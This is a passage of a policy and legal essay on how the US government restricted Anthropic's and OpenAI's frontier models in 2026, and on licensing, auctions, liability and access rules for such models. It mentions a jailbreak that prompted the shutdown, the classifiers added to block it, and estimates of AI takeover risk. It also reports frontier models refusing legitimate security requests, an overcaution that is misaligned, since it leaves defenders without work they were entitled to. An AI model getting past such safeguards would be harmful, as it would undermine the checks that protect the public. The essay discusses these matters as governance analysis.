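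Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One is a regulation that allows BIS to require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries. Lutnick wrote that officials feared such services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But his order also stopped a hospital in Norway from using Fable 5. If the government justified this by arguing that a Russian officer can open an account from Norway, a rule about a few countries would become a rule about all of them, because the same is true of almost every online service.

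The other ground is the Act's section on emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows "interim controls", and Congress gave the example of informing a person that a license is required, so a letter fits the section quite well. It is less clear whether the department met Congress's requirements before using the section. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and notified the public before identifying the models as an emerging technology.

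Kessler told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because "is informed" letters do not require the sign-off that license applications do. His answer may be adequate for the military intelligence rule, but it does not explain how the department met the separate requirements for emerging technologies.

### Does answering a prompt count as an export?

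Whether Lutnick had the power to cut off foreign customers depends partly on what he was trying to control. Even a properly issued letter can only control exports, and a customer of a hosted model never receives the model itself.

| Possible target | What a foreign user receives | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Nothing, because the weights stay on the developer's servers | Well, but the control would mainly affect foreign employees who handle the weights |
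| Access to the running model | The ability to send requests | Poorly, because BIS has not treated remote use of software as an export |
| The model's outputs | Text or code | Perhaps well for particular dangerous outputs, but less well for a whole model |

BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreign customers use software over the internet is not an export if the customers do not receive the software or its source code. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it is a "release". In 2016, BIS explained that being able to access a technology is not in itself a release.

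In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote use. Critics of the order cite the bill as evidence that the department did not already have that power, but it is weak evidence by itself. Members sometimes vote to confirm a power they think an agency may already have, and one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot establish what Congress meant in 2018. The bureau's own opinions are stronger evidence against it.

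The government could argue that access to a model gives away more than the answers themselves, because a rival can collect answers to a huge number of questions and train its own model on them. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing it. But the same argument would apply to object code, which a skilled engineer can work backwards from to get something like the source code, and the export rules still say that giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export. It would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly than a complete working program.

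A more promising argument is based on the models' outputs. Under the Act, controlled technology includes information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Another essay in Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write missile guidance code. An engineer who emailed the same code abroad would clearly have exported it. Rozenshtein thinks that outputs that help an adversary carry out cyberattacks might qualify too.

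But Lutnick named the models, and nearly all of their output is harmless. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on how serious the jailbreak was. This is probably the government's best argument, but it needs evidence that Lutnick did not include in his letter.

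### Who could challenge the order?

Federal agencies usually have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which makes them invite comments on new rules, sets procedures for formal hearings and lets people ask a court to strike down an arbitrary decision. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts most export control decisions from these provisions, but not civil penalties. The department therefore did not have to offer Anthropic a hearing before imposing the license requirement, though it would have had to offer one before fining the company for ignoring the letter.

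Some legal challenges remain possible. Under an earlier export law with a similar exclusion, courts still heard claims that an official had violated the Constitution or exceeded the power Congress granted. But the Supreme Court said in Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025) that claims that an agency exceeded its power rarely succeed, because the challenger must usually show that the agency did something a statute specifically forbids. A judge could therefore think that BIS had misread the word "export" and still leave the order in place.

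Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the US government in Washington on June 23, before Anthropic's own dispute was over. Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The contract helps show that Legion lost something, though it did not bind the government.

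Legion also had to connect its loss to the government. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so the order plainly affected them. Its American staff lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* quotes Legion's answer that Anthropic "took no independent action" and obeyed under threat of punishment. US courts sometimes accept this kind of argument when a third party's reaction was predictable, as Anthropic's arguably was.

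The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which allowed the government to argue that nothing was left for a judge to decide. A court can still hear such a case if the government lifted the controls voluntarily and could easily reimpose them. Without this exception, an agency could issue a legally doubtful order, withdraw it before any ruling and use the same power against another company.

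### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, three days after the shutdown. On June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organizations on a list attached to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved group as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

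Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, while Fable 5 stayed off. This makes sense if officials worried mainly about unknown users, since they could check the organizations on a short list. But the department was now choosing a private company's customers one by one. Export law had never stopped Anthropic from serving Americans, but a large organization with foreign staff could hardly use the model without legal risk until the department had named that organization.

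To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behavior that Amazon had reported. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It would report serious jailbreaks quickly, set up teams to work on the government's research priorities, and give those projects significant computing power. It also agreed to help write a voluntary security standard for the industry. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others had begun drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks by how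 much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they allow, and how easy they are to find and use.

Anthropic presented some of these promises as a continuation of earlier work. But Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's June 30 letter lifting the controls mentioned the company's pledges to deter security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Those pledges go well beyond one flaw in one model. A licensing agency would normally need a statute to impose such conditions. Anthropic offered them while its newest products were off the market, so they are hard to call entirely voluntary.

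Access to Fable 5 began to return on July 1. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported. His wording suggests that he thought he had approved a product, whereas the department approves a transaction in an ordinary export case.

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

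While Fable 5 was still unavailable, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company planned to admit 20 partners at first.

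OpenAI's public and private descriptions of the arrangement differed. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent officials a list. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo seen by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". If Altman's description was accurate, officials had the same control over GPT-5.6 as over Mythos 5, without citing any law.

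The preview covered three models. OpenAI described the strongest, Sol, as its most capable model yet for cybersecurity, although in tests on two web browsers it found flaws but did not produce a complete working attack. The middle model, Terra, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. OpenAI reported that all three models did better on cybersecurity tasks when given more time to reason, so officials may have had a reason to include Terra. But under a published standard, they would have had to explain why Terra needed approval when GPT-5.5 did not.

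OpenAI accepted the limits as the quickest way to a general release, which it expected within weeks, but objected to making them permanent. It argued that the process kept good tools from people who defend computer systems. The company had also just seen what happened to a competitor that turned down an informal request.

### Emergency measure or improvised license?

The order is easiest to defend as an emergency measure. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, and a working cyberattack can do damage within hours. Ten days earlier, Executive Order 14409 had set up only a voluntary review, so officials who thought the model was dangerous had no process designed for stopping it. They also eased the restrictions in stages as Anthropic repaired the flaw. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block an unsafe deployment, but through a process set out in statute.

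Export law was still a strange choice for this purpose. The letter's terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but barred a Dutch security team from doing so. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials wanted the model off the market for everybody and knew that Anthropic could comply only by switching it off. If so, the department used its power over foreigners to impose a ban on Americans that the same law would not have allowed it to order directly.

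Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treated the order as proof that he had been right about the company. The government did not restrict OpenAI's existing models, despite evidence that they had comparable abilities. An administration official denied any connection with the earlier disputes, and the limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later make it less likely that officials were only retaliating against Anthropic. The earlier disputes may still have made officials quicker to resort to compulsion.

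The lack of standards is a more serious problem because it does not depend on anyone's motives. One official told Axios that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security systems. Another told the Financial Times that repairing the jailbreak might be enough. Anthropic could repair the jailbreak but had no control over the government's security systems. Fable 5 still could not resist every jailbreak when the controls ended, so the department must have accepted some remaining risk, but it did not publish a rule for deciding how much.

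Urgency was a reasonable excuse for acting on June 12, before anyone had written such a rule. It was a weaker excuse two weeks later, when the department had time to draw up a list of approved customers. The department could also have explained what Anthropic needed to prove and who would decide, as the four House members had asked it to do by June 26. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026) blames the lack of milder remedies and of a standard way to evaluate models, which leaves officials with emergency controls and private pressure.

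Kessler treated the order as something his bureau could do again. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked him what would make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they declined to take part.

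## Who should receive deployment and access rights?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department decided both whether Anthropic could offer its newest models and which organizations could use them. A licensing statute would do better to separate these decisions. Permission to deploy a model should depend on what the model can do and how well the developer controls it. Decisions about access should also take into account who the user is, because a model that finds software flaws is as useful to a ransomware gang as to a hospital's security staff.

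### Should the number of licenses be limited?

A state gives a driver's license to everyone who passes the test, and AI licenses could work the same way. ControlAI, a group that campaigns about extinction risk from AI, proposes licenses for developers and operators that meet safety requirements, including a license to train any model using more than 10^25 operations. *Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons in AI Regulation via Dynamic Licensing* suggests adjusting licenses based on the results people experience, to separate compliant models from the rest.

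A standard with no limit on the number of licenses suits harms that each model causes separately. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second company's chatbot does not make that advice worse. The agency should reject a model that fails the standard, but it has no safety reason to limit how many it approves among those that pass. A limit would also let license holders charge more, and they would then lobby to keep it.

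The case for limiting the number of companies is stronger when each one adds to the risk of a single catastrophe. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a rule that no company may run more than a 1 percent risk of catastrophe per month. If three companies each ran that risk independently for a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 30 percent. With six companies, it would be just over half. A limit on each company's risk therefore controls the total risk only if the government also limits the number of companies or lowers each company's limit when another enters.

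The group's 1 percent figure is already based on three companies. As an example, the group supposed that racing ahead would carry a 75 percent risk of AI permanently taking control, and that regulation could cut this to about 40 percent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the same proportional cut to a more optimistic starting risk of 25 percent, which the rule would reduce to about 10 percent.

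Such a limit may take a long time to satisfy. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Without safety research, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. A government that promised to keep risk below the ceiling and stay ahead of China might have to break one of those promises.

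### Hearings, lotteries and auctions

If there are more qualified applicants than licenses, officials can pick the ones they prefer. For decades the FCC held long hearings to compare rival applicants for a broadcasting channel. It defended this practice by arguing that frequencies were scarce.

The economist Ronald Coase answered in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that land, labor and steel are scarce too, and nobody concludes that officials must choose who gets them. He proposed that the government define rights to use frequencies and sell them to the highest bidders, who could then resell them. When he presented the idea to the FCC, a commissioner asked him whether it was a joke. Coase argued that as long as bargaining was easy, a frequency would end up with whoever could earn the most from it, regardless of who had it first.

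In the 1980s the FCC began allocating many cellular phone licenses by lottery. One group of investors won the license for Cape Cod in 1989 and sold it to a phone company for about $41 million. The license reached a company that could use it, as Coase had predicted, but the investors got the money instead of the public. The FCC held its first spectrum auction in 1994.

Grandfathering would let companies already selling frontier models continue without hearings or bidding, so their customers would not lose service when a law took effect. But the companies that released models first were not necessarily the most careful. Congress could grandfather existing models only until the agency had tested them, which would protect customers without giving incumbents a permanent advantage.

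An agency that chooses which companies get deployment rights could use that power to punish companies it dislikes. AI Futures Project raises this concern about its own risk limit, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment of a company was biased. A rule that applied the same way to every company would be harder to use against one of them. For example, the group suggests that every frontier company could be required to devote at least 70 percent of its computing power to outside customers and 25 percent to published safety research. That would slow development without anyone having to choose between developers.

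### Three developers and two licenses

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, want to deploy their models, but Congress allows only two licenses. A serious accident with any of the models would cost other people $20 billion, and the developer would pay none of it. The figures below are invented.

| Developer | Already selling? | Expected yearly profit | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected yearly harm to others |
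|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Yes | $1,000 million | 6% | $1,200 million |
| Birch | No | $700 million | 1% | $200 million |
| Cedar | Yes | $400 million | 0.5% | $100 million |

In an auction, each developer would bid up to its expected profit, so Alder and Birch would win.

| Method | Winners | Profit | Expected harm | Profit minus harm | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
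| Auction | Alder, Birch | $1,700 million | $1,400 million | $300 million | 6.9% |
| Grandfathering | Alder, Cedar | $1,400 million | $1,300 million | $100 million | 6.5% |
| Safety ranking | Birch, Cedar | $1,100 million | $300 million | $800 million | 1.5% |

If deployment rights are auctioned, the highest bidder could easily be the most dangerous developer. A developer that skips tests can release its model sooner and spend less on it. If it also removes safeguards, it can sell to customers that a careful rival would turn away. Both choices raise its profit, and therefore the amount it can bid.

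Allowing resale would make the outcome worse. If Cedar held a grandfathered license, Birch could buy it for more than $400 million, and the result would be the same as in the auction. If Cedar had instead received its license through a safety ranking, Alder could buy it in the same way. Alder and Cedar would both gain, but the expected harm to everyone else would rise by $1,100 million a year. An agency that allocates licenses by safety therefore has to test any buyer too.

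A safety ranking can also put a model first even though its expected harm exceeds its benefit. This would happen with Cedar's model if it earned only $50 million and that was a fair measure of its usefulness. Profit is a poor measure of usefulness, however, since a model for rare diseases may earn little and save many lives.

In this example, Congress does not need the limit of two. If it licensed every developer with a yearly accident risk below 2 percent, Birch, Cedar and an equally safe fourth developer would all qualify. But that risk is hard to measure. AI Futures Project notes that the frontier risk report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lacks the numerical estimates such a rule would need. A regulator might have to rank developers by their security, test results and safeguards instead.

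*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an auction in which developers bid with safety instead of money. Any model that meets the regulator's standard may go on sale, and the safest models earn an extra reward. Every developer pays for its own safety improvements, whether or not it wins the reward. One developer could then beat another only by making its model safer. But developers would concentrate on the dangers the regulator can test for and give less attention to others.

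### Should a developer need permission, or only pay for harm?

Alder wins the auction because other people bear the cost of its accidents. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed set out ways to protect people in that position. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to take something must first agree on a price with its holder. Under a liability rule, they can take it without consent but must pay an amount that a court or agency sets. A legislature must decide who holds the entitlement and which rule protects it.

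| Who holds the entitlement | Property rule | Liability rule |
|---|---|---|
| The public, to be free of the danger | The developer may not deploy without permission | The developer may deploy but must pay for the harm |
| The developer, to deploy | The government can stop the model only at a price the developer accepts | The government can stop the model but must pay an amount that a court sets |

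Alder could not realistically ask everyone at risk for permission. One person could hold out for a huge payment, and most people would never hear of the request. A licensing agency solves this by deciding on the public's behalf, while a liability rule lets Alder go ahead without permission and makes it pay afterwards for any harm it causes.

If bidders had to pay for their accidents, Alder would expect to lose $200 million a year and would not bid. Birch's highest bid would fall to $500 million and Cedar's to $300 million, and they would win the two licenses. The auction would have the same result as the safety ranking, without any official having to judge the models in advance.

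This works only if developers can pay. Suppose each company would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion. Alder's expected bill would fall to $300 million a year, so it could bid up to $700 million and would still beat Birch, which could bid up to $650 million. Friedman (2025) proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, which would make more money available for compensation and give companies a reason to monitor each other. But a careful company might have to pay for damage caused by a reckless one, and no payment could make up for human extinction.

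*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies overseen by the government certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This could be worthwhile if certification prevented more harm than the threat of lawsuits did. If certifiers competed for business by being lenient, neither certification nor the threat of those lawsuits would protect the public.

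Calabresi and Melamed also discuss entitlements that the law does not let people sell. Protection from catastrophe is a good candidate. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which designs a market-like way for affected people to decide about deployed AI agents, excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm for this reason. Such harms need a fixed safety limit, whatever anyone is willing to pay.

### Proposals to trade AI permits

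Several writers have nevertheless proposed markets modeled on pollution trading. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, would cap the total computing power used for high-stakes training in a given period. Developers would need permits for each unit of compute, adjusted by a multiplier based on independent evaluations, so a developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same training run. Companies could trade permits and would face random inspections. The government would auction some or all of the permits and could spend the money on testing capacity in countries that lack it.

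Risk weighting could correct the result of the auction in the earlier example. Suppose each developer needed one permit for every percentage point of yearly accident risk, and the government sold only two permits. Birch and Cedar would then win, because Alder would need six permits and could offer at most about $167 million for each. Birch could offer $700 million for the one it needed. Cedar would need only half a permit, so with its $400 million profit it could offer up to $800 million per permit.

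However, someone would have to establish that Alder was six times as dangerous as Birch. Christoph prefers to regulate compute because it is measurable, whereas judging a model's capabilities is subjective, but setting his multiplier requires the same subjective judgment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too imperfect a measure of risk to determine whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. Christoph accepts that compute is not the same as harm, and warns that developers might split up their training runs to stay below the threshold.

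Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would regulate the computing power used to run models for customers, but not to train them. Their aim is to save electricity and help smaller companies. The government would give each large company free allowances according to the formula

A = O × B × C

where O is the amount of computation the company performs, B is a benchmark for the electricity needed per operation, and C is an adjustment that the government can use to reward or penalize the company. If C is 1 and a company uses 20 percent less electricity per operation than the benchmark, it can sell a fifth of its allowances or save them for later.

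Bornstein and Bedi prefer this formula to grandfathering because they think grandfathering gives companies less reason to invest in efficiency. They also reject equal shares, because a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to turn many of them away.

They then show why trading reduces computation. In their model, a company that pays a running cost of a for each operation will perform

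x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

operations, where k describes how quickly extra computation improves performance. If allowances trade at a price of b per operation, the company will replace a with a + b, since every operation uses up an allowance that it could have sold. When k is 1 and allowances cost three times as much as running the computers, the company halves its computation.

But a company that performs more computation receives more free allowances, so the industry's total can grow. That may be acceptable for a scheme meant to encourage efficiency, but it would not limit a shared risk of catastrophe.

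AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and its plan includes a stricter kind of permit. Governments would cap the production of computing hardware and robots in special economic zones, auction permits and let companies trade them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares this to a tax on capital, because governments would pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. Trading suits a cap on total production because one company's chips can replace another's. Governments would also need a safety standard, because trading permits would not show which models are safe to release.

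### How developers choose who gets access

So far, developers have restricted access mostly to protect against cyberattacks. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which offered Mythos Preview for defensive work to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and other large companies, and to roughly 40 more organizations that maintain critical software (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers obtained similar models, and it promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

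By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then invited about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. It chose organizations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need such tools eventually.

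OpenAI's Daybreak program relies more on applications. In August 2026, OpenAI split it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for approved defenders, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity. Many defenders had complained that frontier models refused legitimate requests, according to Axios's *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

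The two tiers differ greatly for advanced work, such as turning several flaws into a complete attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, in the company's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 percent of such requests under ordinary access and 2 percent under Blue, while the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, complied with 95 percent. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so even a trustworthy independent researcher can get at most Blue, which adds almost nothing for these requests.

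By late November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI. An organization approved for Red needed another approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, as well as the risks. It warns that buying a service or signing a commercial agreement does not guarantee access to Daybreak.

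These programs also affect who gets new general models first. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra to Daybreak customers before releasing it more broadly, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A company admitted for its security work may therefore gain an early advantage in its other work.

Government officials also influence some lists, as with Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and the "trusted partners" under Executive Order 14409. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that this makes cooperating with the government a competitive advantage, because partners get the model before their rivals. The arrangement may help protect a power grid, but it also lets officials grant valuable favors.

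### Nationality, need, vetting or price?

Each way of allocating access leaves out some people who should have it and admits some who should not.

| Basis | Its main advantage | Who may lose out | Who may get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Officials can state the rule quickly | Foreign defenders and foreign staff of domestic companies | Domestic criminals |
| Defensive need | Access goes where an attack would do the most damage | Small organizations and independent researchers | Important organizations with poor security |
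| Vetting | The supplier can check identity, purpose and security | People without an institution or the right documents | Skilled liars and dishonest employees of approved companies |
| Price | It rations scarce computing power without lengthy applications | Charities, universities and volunteer programmers | Anyone with enough money, including criminals |

Nationality is the weakest guide to danger, and it is hard to apply. HSF Kramer notes that after the June order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it might collect customers' citizenship and nationality. Even with that information, an international company would have to stop some team members from sharing a tool with their colleagues. The need for defense also often crosses borders because the same software runs in many countries, which is why Glasswing's partners are spread so widely.

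An organization that needs access may not be trustworthy, so Anthropic was right to add security requirements. Its estimate of how many people an attack could affect also favors large organizations, even though attackers can enter a large company through a small supplier. Anthropic reduced this problem by including maintainers of widely used open-source software, who may be unable to afford a frontier model.

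Price is a good way to allocate access when the only problem is a shortage of computing power. Coase's argument then applies, and a higher price encourages customers to save the model for their most valuable work. When misuse is the problem, a developer should first decide who can use the model safely and only then charge for it. Credits like Anthropic's can help approved defenders who cannot pay.

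Vetting is therefore hard to avoid for the most dangerous capabilities, but it gives developers wide discretion, and the applicants may include their own investors, customers and competitors. Favoritism would be easier to detect if developers published their criteria and gave reasons for refusals. Appeals to an outside body would help most where a few developers control tools that an industry needs.

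### What was Cursor's contract worth?

Most customers do not need vetting, because they use the ordinary public models. Their access depends on a contract, which can guarantee little, as the experience of Cursor shows. Cursor is a popular AI programming tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock and completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia.

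On August 28, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed November 12 as the end date. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. It argued that it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice the contract provided for but refused to supply any future models in the meantime.

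The contract gave Cursor 76 days of continued service with existing models. This was far better than what Anthropic's customers got in June, when they had no warning at all. But Cursor had no claim to a longer relationship, despite nearly four years of working together and the $60 billion its new owner paid.

After OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor, programmers who used the tool kept more access than Cursor itself did, because they could still connect it to supported OpenAI models through their own API accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). IDC, a market research firm, thinks the withdrawal turned access into a competitive weapon, because OpenAI sells a rival programming tool called Codex. OpenAI's stated concern about contract violations may be sincere even though the decision also helped its own product.

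US antitrust law offers Cursor limited help. In Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands (1985), the Supreme Court held a dominant ski company liable for ending a profitable arrangement with its smaller rival. But in Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the Court placed that case near the outer limit of antitrust liability and emphasized that companies are generally free to choose their customers. Cursor would also have to show that OpenAI had monopoly power, which would be difficult while Anthropic and Google sell strong programming models.

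### Would a duty to serve everyone work?

Congress could give customers a stronger claim by treating developers as common carriers. The law has long required common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, to serve the public on reasonable and equal terms. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for regulating AI with tools used for networks and utilities, including rules against discrimination.

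A duty of this kind would have made OpenAI's decision about Cursor harder to defend. OpenAI could still have cut off a customer that broke the rules, but it would probably have needed evidence about how Cursor or its new owner had used the product. Violations by Musk's other companies might not have been enough. The statute would have to specify whether a supplier can act on a reasonable fear of a violation or must wait for one to occur.

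Applying the same duty to Daybreak Red would be dangerous, because OpenAI would have to sell an attack tool to anyone who could pay. Congress could limit the duty to models that a developer already offers to the general public. For restricted models, it could require the developer to publish its access criteria and apply them equally. The developer could still vet applicants, but it couldn't reject a qualified defender just because she worked for a competitor.

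Even the narrower duty has drawbacks. Developers do not always have enough computing power for every customer, so regulators would have to decide whether large buyers could pay for priority. A developer might also keep its best model for internal use to avoid having to sell it to rivals. The duty could raise the First Amendment objection to compelled speech.

Common carriage is therefore most useful where customers have few alternatives and cannot easily switch. In a more competitive market, Congress could require suppliers to give business customers longer notice before cutting them off. Customers would then have time to test another model and rewrite their software, but the supplier would not have to keep serving them indefinitely.

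### Access for researchers and allies

Researchers who test a public model's safeguards may have to ask it for things that the developer's terms forbid, so they need protection from both lawsuits and account closures. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), called on developers to promise both protections for good-faith work. In Hohfeld's terms, these would be immunities. They would place little burden on developers, though developers would need a way to distinguish researchers from attackers posing as researchers.

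Other research requires a model's weights, its internal records or a version without safeguards. Guaranteeing that access would give researchers a claim against the developer, and each additional person with access could leak or steal the material. AI Futures Project wants outside risk assessors to have the same access as employees, similar to what METR has received at Anthropic. A law could guarantee this access to a small number of assessors who work in secure conditions, while protecting a much larger group of people who test public models.

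Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, national authorities can approve researchers who want data from very large online platforms to study risks to society. An AI law could follow this model so that developers did not decide which researchers get access. It would also need to provide computing credits, or guaranteed access would mainly benefit researchers at rich universities.

Allied governments worry instead about losing access, since their hospitals, banks and armies may depend on models that the US government can cut off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies, and proposes making access to advanced chips conditional on joining international oversight. Access to models could also be conditional. An ally would agree to protect the models against theft and investigate misuse,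 and the United States would promise to exempt that country from any general ban.

An ordinary regulation would be a weak basis for this promise. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that gave the United States and 18 close partners much easier access to advanced chips than other countries. The next administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to comply with most of it. A treaty or statute would be harder to reverse, but it would take longer to negotiate and might still need an exception for emergencies.

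A country's alliances are an imperfect guide to which of its people can use a model safely. An access agreement with Norway might benefit a criminal in Oslo but would not help a researcher in Brazil. An allied government could instead use its local knowledge to vet and vouch for individual hospitals, utilities and laboratories. Countries left without dependable access would have a reason to build their own models or adopt open-weight ones.

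## When does fairness require notice, a hearing or compensation?

Anyone who receives a right to deploy or use a frontier model may later lose it. US law can protect the holder by providing a hearing to contest the government's reasons or, far less often, by making the government pay for the loss.

### A hearing before the government takes a license

Paul Bell was a clergyman who drove between three rural communities in Georgia. In 1968 a five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car, and her parents claimed $5,000. Bell had no insurance, so the state prepared to suspend his driver's license unless he deposited enough money to cover the claim. He offered to prove that he had not caused the accident, but officials would not consider who was at fault.

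In Bell v. Burson (1971), the Supreme Court held that once a state has issued a license, it cannot take it away without fair procedure, because the holder may need it to earn a living. Georgia's law was meant to protect accident victims from drivers who might owe them money, so before suspending Bell's driver's license, the state had to hold a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that he would owe anything.

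Mark and Scher conclude that an AI agency may likewise have to give a developer a hearing on its degree of fault before ending its license. They are unsure how Bell applies when the agency's reason has nothing to do with fault. On the most natural reading, a hearing must address whatever question the statute makes decisive. If a license depends on whether a model can help someone build a weapon, the developer needs a chance to dispute the test results, but evidence that it acted carefully would not help.

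Bell does not settle how elaborate the hearing must be. In 1972 Social Security officials decided that George Eldridge was no longer disabled and stopped his benefits. They had told him their reasons and let him answer in writing, but he wanted to appear in person first. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Supreme Court held that the written exchange was enough, because he could have a full hearing later and collect back payments if he won. Courts still weigh the three factors it used:

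- how important the threatened interest is to its holder
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much further safeguards would help
- what the government is trying to protect, and what more procedure would cost it

If an agency wants to suspend a licensed frontier model, the first factor favors the developer. Eldridge could recover his lost benefits, but federal agencies do not ordinarily pay a company for sales lost during a wrongful suspension. Rivals may also have released better models by the time the suspension ends.

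The second factor also favors the developer. The Court trusted the decision about Eldridge partly because it rested on routine medical reports. Tests of frontier models are not yet routine, and the results can change with the wording of a request or the tools a model has. An agency could prevent some mistakes with little effort by giving the developer the test records and letting it try to reproduce the results. In June, by contrast, Anthropic complained that it had received only spoken evidence of the flaw in Fable 5.

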